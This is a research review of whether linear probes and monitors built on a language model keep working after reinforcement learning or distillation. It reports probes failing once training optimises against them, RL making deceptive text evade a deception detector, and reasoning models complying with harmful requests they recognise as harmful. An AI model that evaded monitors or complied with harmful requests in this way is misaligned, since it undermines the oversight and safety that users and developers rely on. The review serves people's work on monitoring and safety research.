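For a Stanford reinforcement-learning course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four small numbers into an equation that reaches a target. A program checks the answer exactly. The starting checkpoint had already been fine-tuned on the task with supervised learning, so the comparison covers only reinforcement learning, not the whole path from a base model. They used 100 steps of REINFORCE leave-one-out, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the model's other answers to the same problem. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 28.6% to 53.5% on a small test of 50 problems.

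The probe used the activation at the marker that ends the model's reasoning to predict whether the following answer would be correct. On held-out problems, its AUC rose from 0.912 before reinforcement learning to 0.982 after it (0.904 and 0.980 in a table with balanced classes). These scores come from five-fold cross-validation at each checkpoint, which implies that Yeung and Ramaswamy refitted the probe each time. The rise therefore shows that correctness became easier to read linearly, but not how well the probe fitted before reinforcement learning would have worked afterward.

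The paper covers frozen probes only briefly, reporting that they kept an AUC of at least 0.95 when moved between checkpoints at the same token position. If that includes the step from the supervised checkpoint to the reinforcement-learned one, the frozen probe kept at least about 80% of the separation the refitted probe achieved. Changing the token position had a bigger effect. Within a single checkpoint, directions fitted at different positions had cosines of 0.10 or less, so they were nearly orthogonal.

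The AUC also didn't rise at every position. It fell from 0.887 to 0.852 at words expressing confidence, such as "verified", and stayed at 0.562 at randomly chosen positions. Each checkpoint apparently read its own solutions, so part of the rise may come from changes in the reasoning the model writes rather than in how it processes text.

The model often wrote several answers to one problem. In 490 solutions, the first answer was correct and the last was wrong. A probe fitted at the start of each answer gave the first one an average correctness score of 0.856 and the last one 0.154. For solutions that were wrong throughout, the score stayed near 0.09. The activations therefore held little trace of the earlier correct answer after the model replaced it. Yeung and Ramaswamy take this as evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning teaches a model to know the right answer and state another,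 at least in a model this small. Probing their 1.5-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning also gave an AUC of 0.974, but that model rarely wrote more than one answer, so they could not repeat this analysis on it.

When the model was trained to raise the probe's score instead of the checking program's, its accuracy fell by 22 to 25 percentage points, because it learned stylistic features that the probe had associated with correct answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that steering along the probe's direction began to affect accuracy after this training. The effect was 8 points above that of a random direction, compared with a range of 7 points below to 2 above in earlier tests on about a hundred problems. This is weak evidence that the direction's effect changed, but the large fall in accuracy shows that a probe can fail quickly once training optimises against it.

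### Moved representation or changed belief

A truth probe's accuracy can fall for two reasons that call for different responses. The reasoning-trained model may represent truth along a different direction, which makes the probe out of date, or it may now treat different statements as true. In the second case, the probe may still work perfectly, and its outputs may differ from the labels because the model's own judgments do.

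Suppose a probe ranks 100 true and 100 false statements perfectly, and after further training the model treats 20 of the false ones as true. A probe that tracks the model's answers exactly will score those 20 like the true statements, so its AUC will fall to 0.90 against the original labels but stay at 1 against the model's new answers. The AUC could also fall to 0.90 because the direction the probe reads has moved in the model's activations. In that case the errors would be spread over all the statements, and refitting the probe on the original labels would recover the loss. When the model's answers have changed, refitting would not recover it unless the new probe learned to recognise the 20 statements by their topic.

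The Qwen results from Nutter and colleagues at first look like changed belief. The native version barely lost accuracy on plain facts but became much worse at separating real things from fictional ones. Its answers shifted in the same direction. Asked whether the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, was real or fictional, the unmodified model gave "real" a probability of 3%, and the native version gave it 53%. For Harry Potter, the probabilities were 1% and 55%. Training on documents about an invented company had made the model more likely to call other fictional things real.

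The details fit less well. In the model's answers, real things stayed at about 91% and made-up ones rose from about 6% to 60%. If the probe had only tracked this change, its scores for made-up things should have moved most. Instead, they rose only from 45% to 50%, while its scores for real things fell from 76% to 60%. This drift towards the middle looks more like the probe losing some of its signal. Probably the probe both tracked the change in the model's answers and lost some signal, and the lower accuracy on facts in the chat format supports the second explanation.

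Llama's answers changed at least as drastically, with the gap between real and made-up things shrinking from 78 points to 23. The gap in the probe's scores shrank from 29 points to 11. Yet the AUC for real against not real fell only from 0.843 to 0.819, because the scores moved closer together without changing order much. Judging by the AUC alone, the model's beliefs would seem to have barely changed.

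Honesty is harder to judge than factual truth because the label depends on what counts as deception. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on a coding task can shift a model's representations until its deceptive text no longer triggers a deception detector. A model rewarded for hard-coding test answers might still represent this as cheating, but along a direction the detector no longer reads, or it might have stopped representing it as cheating. Comparing the detector with the model's answers helps less here than it does for facts, since a deceptive model may also misreport its own conduct. If a refitted probe also detected other kinds of dishonesty, that would be better evidence that the model still represents the concept along a different direction.

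The direct test for factual truth would be to fit a probe on a pre-trained base model and apply it unchanged to a successor trained by reinforcement learning to reason. None of the experiments above did this. Du and colleagues and Shrivastava and Holtzman tested transfer from base models to instruction-tuned ones, Nutter and colleagues started from post-trained models, and Yeung and Ramaswamy started from a fine-tuned checkpoint and probed for answer correctness.

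OLMo-3-32B would suit the test because it has a checkpoint from before post-training and, on its reasoning branch, checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and early and late in reinforcement learning. Nutter and colleagues used these checkpoints to compare adapters, and a truth probe they fitted for this model averaged an AUC of 0.899 on held-out topics. However, the final reasoning model gave real things an average probability of only 77% of being real, compared with 94% for the instruction-tuned model from the same starting checkpoint. They suspect that the chat format and its thinking tokens caused the gap. An experimenter who used the model's answers as the reference for its beliefs would first have to choose a format, for instance one that lets the model finish its reasoning before it answers.

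## Results for harmful requests

Frozen probes have been tested directly on reasoning models for harmful requests, but not for truthfulness. Tsatsos tested probes from four base models on two successors of each, the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from it and the chat model that its original developer released. The probes kept nearly all their accuracy on both, even though the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Tsatsos left out reinforcement learning because the available checkpoints had barely changed from their base models.

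### Accuracy on the successors

Each AUC in the table below is an average over the eight held-out groups of XSTest prompts. The last two columns give the share of class separation that the frozen probe kept and the share expected from the rotation alone, which is cos θ.

| Base model | Successor | AUC on base | Frozen AUC on successor | Change | Own probe's AUC | Rotation | Share kept | cos θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
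| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | −0.003 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | −0.011 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | +0.003 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | +0.010 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.878 | 0.872 | −0.006 | 0.899 | 33.6° | 0.91 | 0.83 |
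| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.908 | 0.925 | +0.017 | 0.948 | 24.2° | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.899 | 0.926 | +0.027 | 0.951 | 17.4° | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 0.931 | 0.938 | +0.006 | 0.948 | 17.1° | 0.99 | 0.96 |

(Tsatsos calculated the changes and shares group by group, so they differ slightly from what the rounded averages give.)

The frozen probe's AUC fell by at most 0.011 on any distilled model. None of the four changes is distinguishable from zero, but a loss close to the 0.05 that Duan counts as a big drop remains possible for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The confidence interval for that model reaches down to −0.045, and the true interval is wider because the eight training sets overlap.

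On the instruction-tuned models, three of the four frozen probes improved. In all eight pairs, a probe refitted on the successor model scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the base model's probe had scored on the base model, so the later training had made harmful and harmless requests easier to separate. The frozen probe showed part of that improvement. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, it gained 0.027, while the refitted probe gained 0.052.

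Losses on some kinds of request were much larger than the average. When Tsatsos used one fixed layer per family, the probe's average AUC fell by 0.019 on distilled Llama-3.1-8B (the paper's text gives 0.013 as the largest loss, but its table lists 0.019 for this model). The AUC fell by 0.125 on prompts about historical events and by 0.062 on prompts about privacy, while the other six groups together gained slightly. The historical group has only 50 prompts, so its drop may be mostly noise. Still, a monitor for one kind of request could do worse than the average suggests.

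The result holds across layers. Tsatsos also used the base model's difference-of-means direction at every layer of every network to classify the successor's activations, and the largest loss was 0.030, at layer 24 of distilled Llama-3.1-8B. The 32B models ran in 4-bit precision to fit in memory. This probably matters little, since Duan found that frozen probes had a big drop in at most 3.3% of cases after a model's weights were stored at lower precision.

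### What the rotation cost

Distillation turned the direction for harmful requests by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees, and instruction tuning turned it by 17.1 to 33.6. Tsatsos sees no clear relation between the angle and the change in AUC, but there is some sign of one on XSTest. Across the eight pairs, the correlation between angle and change is about −0.78, and among the four distilled models the change falls steadily as the angle grows. On the independent prompts described below, the correlation is only about −0.37. Eight pairs built on four base models are too few to settle the question, and the changes are about the size of the noise. If larger turns do reduce accuracy, the reduction at 35 degrees was about 0.01 of AUC.

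The loss is easier to see when measured as class separation. The frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models, 6 to 16 percentage points more than cos θ predicts. All four families showed this surplus, and Tsatsos reports a p-value of 0.035 for it, but from only four values. For three of the four families, the interval around the surplus includes zero. The instruction-tuned models showed no consistent surplus, with the share kept above cos θ in two families and below it in the other two (p = 0.84). The angle is a poor guide to the loss, as Qwen2.5-14B illustrates. Instruction tuning turned its direction by only 17.4 degrees, but the frozen probe kept 88% of the separation, the same share as in distilled Llama, where the direction turned by 35.1 degrees.

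The rotation caused by distillation was not specific to the direction for harmful requests. Tsatsos compared this rotation with that of 38 control directions built from labels unrelated to safety. In three of the four families, the direction for harmful requests rotated slightly more than all 35 controls based on arbitrary divisions of the prompts. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it rotated less than all of them. The margins were about 0.01 in cosine, or roughly one degree at these angles. The control based on prompt length rotated more than the direction for harmful requests in every family.

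### Prompts from another source

Tsatsos then trained each probe on all 450 XSTest prompts and tested it on 2,474 prompts from two other datasets. Of these, 1,319 are OR-Bench requests that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation judged safe, and 655 are OR-Bench requests that it judged toxic. The other 500 are ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, such as a request for tips on staying healthy, which show how often a probe flags text that has nothing to do with safety. The AUCs below measure how well the probes separate the toxic OR-Bench requests from the harmless ones that sound harmful. (The frozen scores are the base scores plus the changes that Tsatsos reports.)

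| Base model | Base probe on base | Frozen on distilled | Distilled model's own | Frozen on instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 0.737 | 0.746 | 0.763 | 0.735 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.713 | 0.693 | 0.752 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.815 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 0.825 | 0.847 | 0.851 | 0.871 |

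The frozen probe's AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053 between the base model and its successors. The intervals around these changes are more trustworthy than those for XSTest because the prompts are independent of each other and of the training data. Two of the changes on the distilled models were clearly different from zero, a gain of 0.042 for Llama-3.1-8B and a loss of 0.015 for Qwen2.5-32B. All four changes on the instruction-tuned models were gains.

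Transfer to the instruction-tuned models looks weaker when the frozen probe is compared with each successor's own probe. The frozen probe scored 0.059 below Llama's own probe and 0.060 below Qwen2.5-14B's, so it kept only about three quarters of the class separation in each. On the distilled models, it kept 91% to 99%.

### How much the probes read beyond the words

On XSTest, the probes clearly detected more than alarming vocabulary. The base models' probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best of the four text-only baselines, a character classifier, had an AUC of 0.728. The two baselines that count words scored 0.679 and 0.680, and prompt length scored 0.508. The probes beat the character classifier in every held-out group of every family, by 0.15 to 0.20 on average.

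On OR-Bench, the character classifier scored 0.640, and the base models' probes had a smaller advantage over it, from 0.03 (Llama-3.1-8B) to 0.20 (Qwen2.5-32B). For Llama, the confidence intervals of the probe and the classifier overlap. The frozen probes also beat the classifier on the distilled models, by 0.07 to 0.19, so the part of the signal that goes beyond words survived distillation to a similar degree.

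A monitor also needs a threshold, and the probes did worst on this. The table gives the percentage of requests that each base model's probe flagged at its default threshold of zero, where the predicted probabilities of "unsafe" and "safe" are equal. For the last column, Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and applied it to the toxic requests in OR-Bench.

| Base model | Toxic requests | Harmless but alarming requests | Ordinary instructions | Toxic requests, threshold set on XSTest |
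|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67 | 29 | 3 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 35 | 1 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70 | 42 | 3 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81 | 29 | 0 | 34 |

The probes almost never flagged ordinary instructions, and they separated these from toxic requests with AUCs of 0.944 to 0.998. But they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. They seem to respond at least partly to a sensitive topic or a threatening tone. The problem existed before any transfer, and distillation made it worse.

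The XSTest threshold failed because the probe scores OR-Bench's toxic requests lower than XSTest's unsafe prompts. A threshold tuned to catch nine in ten harmful requests in XSTest would have caught only between one in five and one in three in OR-Bench, even on the model the probe came from. Anyone reusing a probe therefore has to reset its threshold for new kinds of prompts as well as new models.

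Tsatsos also tried to interpret the harmfulness direction with the logit lens, which passes the direction through the model's output layer to score every token in the vocabulary. In Qwen2.5-14B, the top tokens included "anonymous" and "contraception" for the base model and "anonymous" and "privacy" for the distilled one. These words occur in XSTest's unsafe prompts, and no refusal words such as "sorry" appeared. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the top tokens were unreadable fragments. Tsatsos bases no conclusions on this, but the readable lists are consistent with a direction that responds partly to the topics of the training prompts.

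### Other prompts and other formats

XSTest may be an easy dataset for testing probe transfer. In Duan's tests of updated chat models, a frozen probe trained on XSTest had a large drop in AUC in only 7.9% of cases, compared with 35.9% for a probe trained on harmfulness labels from WildGuardMix, a larger collection of prompts. Part of the gap comes from the AUC scale. The XSTest probe started at a median of 0.993 and had to lose about 35% of its class separation for its AUC to fall by 0.05, while the WildGuardMix probe started at 0.946 and had to lose only about 22%. The content of the later training also mattered, since the WildGuardMix probe got worse mainly after fine-tuning on safety behaviour and was much more stable after fine-tuning on the removal of private information. DeepSeek's distillation data was reasoning text from another model, so the privacy fine-tuning may be the better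 comparison for a distilled successor.

Prompt format could matter more. Tsatsos used raw text without chat markers. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small chat models from larger ones in the same families, using ordinary instructions from the Dolly dataset. They did this once with chat markers in the training text and once without. They then compared the difference-of-means direction between harmful and harmless prompts before and after distillation, giving all models the prompts in chat format.

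| Student model | Training text | Cosine with the original direction | Distance between class averages, before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | With chat markers | 0.53 | 368.8 | 175.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Without | 0.99 | 368.8 | 355.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | With chat markers | 0.75 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Without | 0.97 | 20.4 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | With chat markers | 0.54 | 118.5 | 83.2 |
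| Qwen2.5-3B | Without | 0.99 | 118.5 | 110.7 |

With chat markers in the training text, the direction turned by about 41 to 58 degrees, more than in any of Tsatsos's pairs. Both the turn and the shorter distance between the classes would reduce the separation a frozen probe measures. Along Gemma's original direction, the class averages would be 175.6 × 0.53 ≈ 93 apart, about a quarter of the original distance, if both figures describe the same layer. Budathoki and colleagues did not test a frozen probe or report the spread within each class, so an AUC can't be calculated from these figures. If the classes were originally very far apart, a probe could lose three quarters of the separation and still rank most prompts correctly.

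There are other reasons not to compare these angles directly with Tsatsos's. The cosines come from unscaled activations, which makes them less reliable. The harmless prompts came from Dolly, the dataset that the students had just trained on, so some of the change in direction may reflect how the models now process that dataset. The students were also chat models learning from other chat models, without long reasoning. Still, the experiment suggests that training may change activations most in the format it uses. The students trained without chat markers were tested in a format that their distillation had not used, and their directions hardly moved. If DeepSeek's distillation behaves the same way, tests on raw text would understate how far the direction turns when the distilled model runs in its own chat format.

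### Recognising harm and complying anyway

Tsatsos never asked the models to answer the requests. The frozen probes' success is therefore evidence that the distilled models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but not that they refuse the harmful ones.

Reasoning models can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply with it. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) asked reasoning models to label 313 harmful prompts from the StrongReject benchmark as safe or unsafe. The models each labelled 95% to 99% of the prompts unsafe. When they received the same prompts as ordinary requests, they gave harmful answers to 60% to 95% of them, as judged by another language model. The models they were trained from did so for under 5%. The training had covered mathematics, code or other reasoning tasks, not harmful requests. Some models had learned from another model's reasoning,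 some through reinforcement learning alone, and one through both.

The labelling test contains no harmless prompts, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. It also measures the models' stated judgements, which may differ from what a linear probe can detect. But it provides one of the few results on harm recognition that include models trained only by reinforcement learning, and that result makes it unlikely that these models comply because they no longer recognise harmful requests.

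When Budathoki and colleagues distilled Llama without chat markers, its harmfulness direction barely changed (a cosine of 0.97) and the distance between the classes grew slightly. Yet the share of harmful requests it complied with on the HarmBench benchmark rose from 12% to 30%. A frozen probe would probably have kept working on this model even though the model had become much less safe.

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) likewise reports that models generally refused fewer risky questions after distillation, based on six pairs of models. In two of the pairs, the models before distillation are Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and harmful answers became more common after distillation. However, Tsatsos traces DeepSeek's 14B and 32B distilled models to the plain base models. If these are the same distilled models, each was trained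 from the same base as the Instruct model it is compared with, and may never have learned that model's refusals.

This gap may arise partly because models store harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. The 2025 paper *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that in chat models, activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while activations at the template tokens after it clustered by whether the model refused. Removing those template tokens reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusals of harmful instructions from 96% to 59%. Tsatsos's probes averaged activations over the last eight tokens of a raw prompt without a template, so they probably detected harmfulness rather than refusal. A probe on the template tokens might detect refusal instead and transfer quite differently.

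Refusal itself transferred poorly in the experiments of Du and colleagues. They added a refusal direction, the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts, to a chat model's activations while the model read harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 100% of the requests when they added its own direction and 8% when they added the base model's. The figures were 75% and 9% for Gemma-2-9B and 68% and 27% for Qwen1.5-0.5B. However, a Llama model with only supervised fine-tuning refused 85% of harmless requests when they added the base direction. The two Llama directions came from different token positions and prompt formats, which could explain some of the mismatch, but for Gemma and Qwen the layer and position were the same. These results are compatible with the successful transfer of harmfulness probes, because a direction can separate two kinds of request well and still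 have little effect on the response. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that removing refusal directions from four reasoning models increased harmful compliance less reliably than in chat models.

Predicting whether a reasoning model will comply with a harmful request may require probing its chain of thought. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) fitted probes to seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B, using labels from the models' real responses to potentially malicious prompts. Probes that combined activations from the whole chain of thought predicted harmful responses better than probes that used a single token. The training text did not have to come from the model being probed. On Qwen3-14B, probes fitted on harmfulness examples placed in a template had an AUC of 0.959, compared with 0.971 for probes fitted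 on the model's own messages. All of these probes were fitted on the reasoning model's activations, so the scores do not measure transfer from a base model.

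## Results for task type, sentiment and reasoning behaviour

The direction found by Tsatsos's harmfulness probes turned by at most 35 degrees in distilled and chat models. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with GRPO turned the direction separating reasoning problems from factual questions by about 63 degrees on average in a small Qwen model. A probe fitted on the GRPO model still separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, which suggests that the model kept the distinction but represented it in a different direction. However, Nabi does not report how well the original direction works on the GRPO model, and it is unclear which model served as the base.

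### Reasoning problems and factual questions

The experiment tests an idea from *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models* (Hong, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which proposed that a single linear feature determines whether a model reasons its way to an answer or uses memorised patterns. A later training method computes such a direction once, before GRPO begins, and uses it throughout training to favour answers that look more like reasoning. If GRPO changes this direction, the method may be using an outdated one.

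Nabi used 400 prompts, half of them mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH-500 and half factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. In a first version of the dataset, prompt length alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.994, so Nabi matched the two groups on length, which reduced the AUC to 0.66. Nabi ran both models on the same prompts and recorded the last token's activation (1,024 numbers) at each of the 28 layers, then fitted a separate difference-of-means direction and logistic-regression probe for each model at every layer.

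| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine between the two models' difference-of-means directions, average over layers | 0.453 |
| The same cosine at the worst layer | 0.173 |
| Cosine between the two models' probe weights, average over layers | 0.445 |
| Drift (1 minus the cosine between the two models' activations for the same prompt), first layer | 0.013 |
| Drift, last layer | 0.511 |
| Own probe's AUC at the best layer, base model | 1.000 |
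| Own probe's AUC at the best layer, GRPO model | 1.000 |

The directions agreed well in the earliest layers, differed most around layer 15, and came partly back together in later layers.

Sampling error cannot explain a rotation this large. The GRPO model's own probe was 99.5% accurate, which corresponds to a class separation of about 5.2 standard deviations if the scores are normally distributed. With that separation and 200 prompts per class, two independent estimates of the same direction would have a cosine of about 0.96 if the activations varied in 100 directions, and about 0.7 even if they varied equally in all 1,024. The fitting method does not explain it either, because the difference-of-means direction and the probe weights had an average cosine of 0.85 within the base model.

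### The missing frozen score

As Nabi points out, the AUC of the GRPO model's own probe depends only on that model's activations and would be the same whatever the angle between the two directions. The perfect score therefore shows that the concept was not lost, but not whether it stayed in the same direction or moved. Testing this would require the AUC of the base model's direction on the GRPO model's activations.

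The cosine gives only a rough idea of that AUC. If the classes were spherical Gaussians with a separation of 5.2, a direction with a cosine of 0.453 would have an AUC of about 0.95, and one with a cosine of 0.173 would have about 0.74. Real activations are not spherical, and Tsatsos's frozen probes kept more of their separation on distilled models than expected from the angle. The old direction could therefore be nearly as good as the new one at most layers, or nearly useless at some.

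The calculation would be easy, because Nabi saved both models' activations for all 400 prompts. It would also be more useful than the angle to anyone reusing the direction during training. Nabi suggests re-estimating the direction as training continues, but says the experiment did not test this.

### Which model served as the base

Nabi describes the base as a "custom Qwen3-0.6B base implementation" but does not specify exactly which weights it uses. Qwen released two models of this size: Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has had no post-training, and Qwen3-0.6B, which can already reason at length before it answers. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3-0.6B as a fine-tuned successor of Qwen3-0.6B-Base.

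The GRPO model was trained from Qwen3-0.6B, according to Hugging Face's *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger* and a page from the hosting company Featherless, *Qwen3 0.6B GRPO GSM8K Think* (2025). If Nabi loaded Qwen3-0.6B, the comparison measures the effect of GRPO on a model that could already reason. If Nabi loaded Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the 63 degrees also reflect everything Qwen did to turn its base model into a reasoning model, and GRPO may have contributed very little.

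The available evidence is mixed. Another checkpoint, Open Post-Training System's *Qwen3-0.6B RLVR-GRPO*, comes from a project whose code is under Nabi's name. Its listed base model is Qwen3-0.6B, and it uses a custom loader. This suggests that Nabi normally worked with the post-trained model, but it doesn't show which weights the paper used.

According to Hugging Face, GRPO raised the model's score on GSM8K's test questions from 56.3% to 60.7%, and the last checkpoint listed is number 180. The starting model's official score is 59.6%, so the gain may be closer to one point. It would be surprising if such a light run had brought the average cosine between last-layer activations down to 0.49, when the reinforcement-learning checkpoints in Tsatsos's preliminary run stayed at 0.9998 or higher. A learning rate high enough to do that would probably have changed the model's mathematical performance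 more, in one direction or the other.

A software mismatch could also inflate the numbers. For example, if the custom code returned the last layer's activations before normalisation and the GRPO model's code returned them afterwards, the last layer would appear to have drifted even if the weights were identical. That error would not affect the middle layers, where the directions differed most. Running Qwen3-0.6B-Base, Qwen3-0.6B and the GRPO model through the same code would settle the question. Until someone does this, the 63 degrees can't be attributed to reinforcement learning.

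### Raw cosines and drift

Nabi computed all the cosines on raw activations, where a few very large coordinates can dominate the result. This could have inflated the change or hidden part of it. Rescaling the coordinates as Tsatsos did would show which.

Nabi treats the drift in activations as independent evidence that the direction turned, but activations can drift a lot without the direction turning. Suppose reasoning prompts sit at (10, 1, 0) in the base model and factual questions at (10, −1, 0), and training adds 17 to the third coordinate of every activation. The cosine between old and new activations is 0.51, a drift of 0.49. But the difference between the classes is still (0, 2, 0), so a frozen probe along it ranks every prompt as before.

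Nabi also built no control directions from unrelated labels, and acknowledges that without them the cosine can't distinguish a rotation specific to the task-type direction from a general change of coordinates. Tsatsos's controls suggested a general change in distilled models.

### What word counts leave to explain

A classifier that used only the words of the prompts had an AUC of 0.991 and an accuracy of 96%, compared with 1.000 and 99.75% for the probe on the base model's activations. The word classifier got 16 of the 400 prompts wrong and the probe got one wrong, so using activations improved the result by only about 15 prompts.

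The activations separate the groups more cleanly than the words do (by at least 5 standard deviations, compared with about 3.4), but the extra separation could also come from the difference in subject. One group consists entirely of mathematics problems and the other of trivia questions, so a probe only has to recognise mathematics, and the activations of any usable language model would almost certainly allow that. The perfect AUC after GRPO is therefore close to what one would expect from any successor.

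Nabi therefore describes the direction as separating these task groups rather than as a general axis of reasoning. A harder test would keep the subject the same and vary what the question requires, for example by comparing "Who proved Fermat's last theorem?" with a number-theory problem. Another test would train the probe on GSM8K and PopQA and test it on MATH-500 and TriviaQA, where a probe that had learned the style of particular datasets would lose accuracy.

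### Topic probes after prolonged reinforcement learning

Chan and colleagues fitted a linear probe for the topic of news articles on one model and applied it unchanged to its successor. The first pair was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by distillation. The second was that distilled model and NV-ProRL, which Nvidia trained from it with an unusually long run of reinforcement learning. That run changed the activations more than the other reinforcement-learning runs in the study did, so the second pair tested whether the probe still worked after a substantial change, unlike the pairs Tsatsos set aside.

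Chan and colleagues report that the linear news-topic probe transferred across the reinforcement-learning step but degraded across distillation. The words in a news article reveal much of its topic, and the study did not compare the probe with a classifier that reads only words, so the successful transfer is weak evidence about deeper representations. But the test was at least hard enough to detect a change, since the same probe lost accuracy under distillation. The reinforcement learning started from a distilled reasoning model, so the result covers additional reinforcement learning rather than the whole path from a base model.

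The loss under distillation seems to conflict with Tsatsos, whose frozen harmfulness probes worked almost as well after it. One possible reason is that Chan and colleagues measured accuracy and Tsatsos measured AUC. A topic probe computes one score per topic and picks the highest. If training shifts every activation by a vector a, the score of topic k changes by w_k·a, which differs between topics and can push many articles towards the same wrong one. A shift of this kind would not change an AUC. Chan and colleagues also used different texts and smaller models than any of Tsatsos's.

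Chan and colleagues also measured how much training mixed the coordinates of the activations. They searched for the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's and scored how close it came to matching coordinates one to one. A score of 1 means each coordinate matches a single coordinate in the other model, and a score near 0 means each is spread over nearly all of them. They did this on a larger Qwen model's long solutions to competition mathematics problems and on exam questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro).

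| Starting model | Successor | Training | Score on mathematical reasoning | Score on exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | NV-ProRL | Prolonged reinforcement learning | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B-Preview | Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | zero_ppo_think_Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.63 | 0.99 |
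| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL-Zoo | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0.95 | 1.00 |

These 1.5B models have 1,536 coordinates. A score of 0.83 means that a typical coordinate of one model spreads over the equivalent of about three coordinates of the other, and a score of 0.16 means about 470. Chan and colleagues describe the rotation after prolonged reinforcement learning as close to one-to-one. That description holds for the exam questions, but on mathematical reasoning the rotation was almost as mixed as after distillation. The low scores may exaggerate the change, because the best rotation is poorly determined in directions where the activations barely vary.

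The gap between the two columns matters for monitoring. Reinforcement learning barely changed the coordinates on ordinary exam questions, but changed them much more on the kind of text it had trained the models to write. News articles are more like the exam questions, so a topic probe's success on them is weak evidence that a frozen probe would work inside a chain of thought.

Other similarity measures can't replace a frozen probe. Chan and colleagues found that the overall arrangement of activations, measured with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), changed little under reinforcement learning. But CKA ignores rotations, so if training rotated every activation by 90 degrees, CKA would still be 1, while a frozen probe could drop to chance. Chan and colleagues prove that if the successor's activations are the base model's multiplied by a matrix A, a frozen probe with weights w gives the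 same scores on all inputs only if Aw = w.

Their measure of local structure showed more change. For each token, they compared its ten nearest neighbours in the two models. On average, about 6.5 of the ten were the same after prolonged reinforcement learning, compared with about 1.3 after distillation.

The paper's main experiment turned the models into text-embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector for tasks such as search. On three benchmarks, embedding models built from models further trained with reinforcement learning scored within 0.7 points of those built from their starting models. But Chan and colleagues retrained every model on about 1.6 million examples before testing, which could have erased earlier differences. The similar scores show that reinforcement learning left the models about as good a starting point for embeddings as before, but they are weak evidence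 about whether a probe trained on the starting model would still work.

### Strategic information in a board game

Reinforcement learning might improve a model's play at a game by teaching it to represent the game better. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, tested this idea in tic-tac-toe, where a program can list all 5,478 legal positions and compute the best move in each. They trained two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama-3.2 model, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using GRPO with rewards for legal moves, best moves and correct formatting. All three were already instruction-tuned, so the paper's "base" models are chat models.

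Before GRPO training, the models chose the best move in 0.4% to 8% of positions, even when the software forced them to use the required answer format. After training, they chose it in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and setting.

Nagar and Tan then fitted probes on the last token of the prompt, separately for the starting model and the trained one. These are the AUCs at the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best player:

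| What the probe predicts | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Early, middle or late game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Whether the position is reachable in a legal game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Dominant pattern on a row, column or diagonal | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| Strategic situation, such as a guaranteed win or a forced block | 0.686 | 0.684 |

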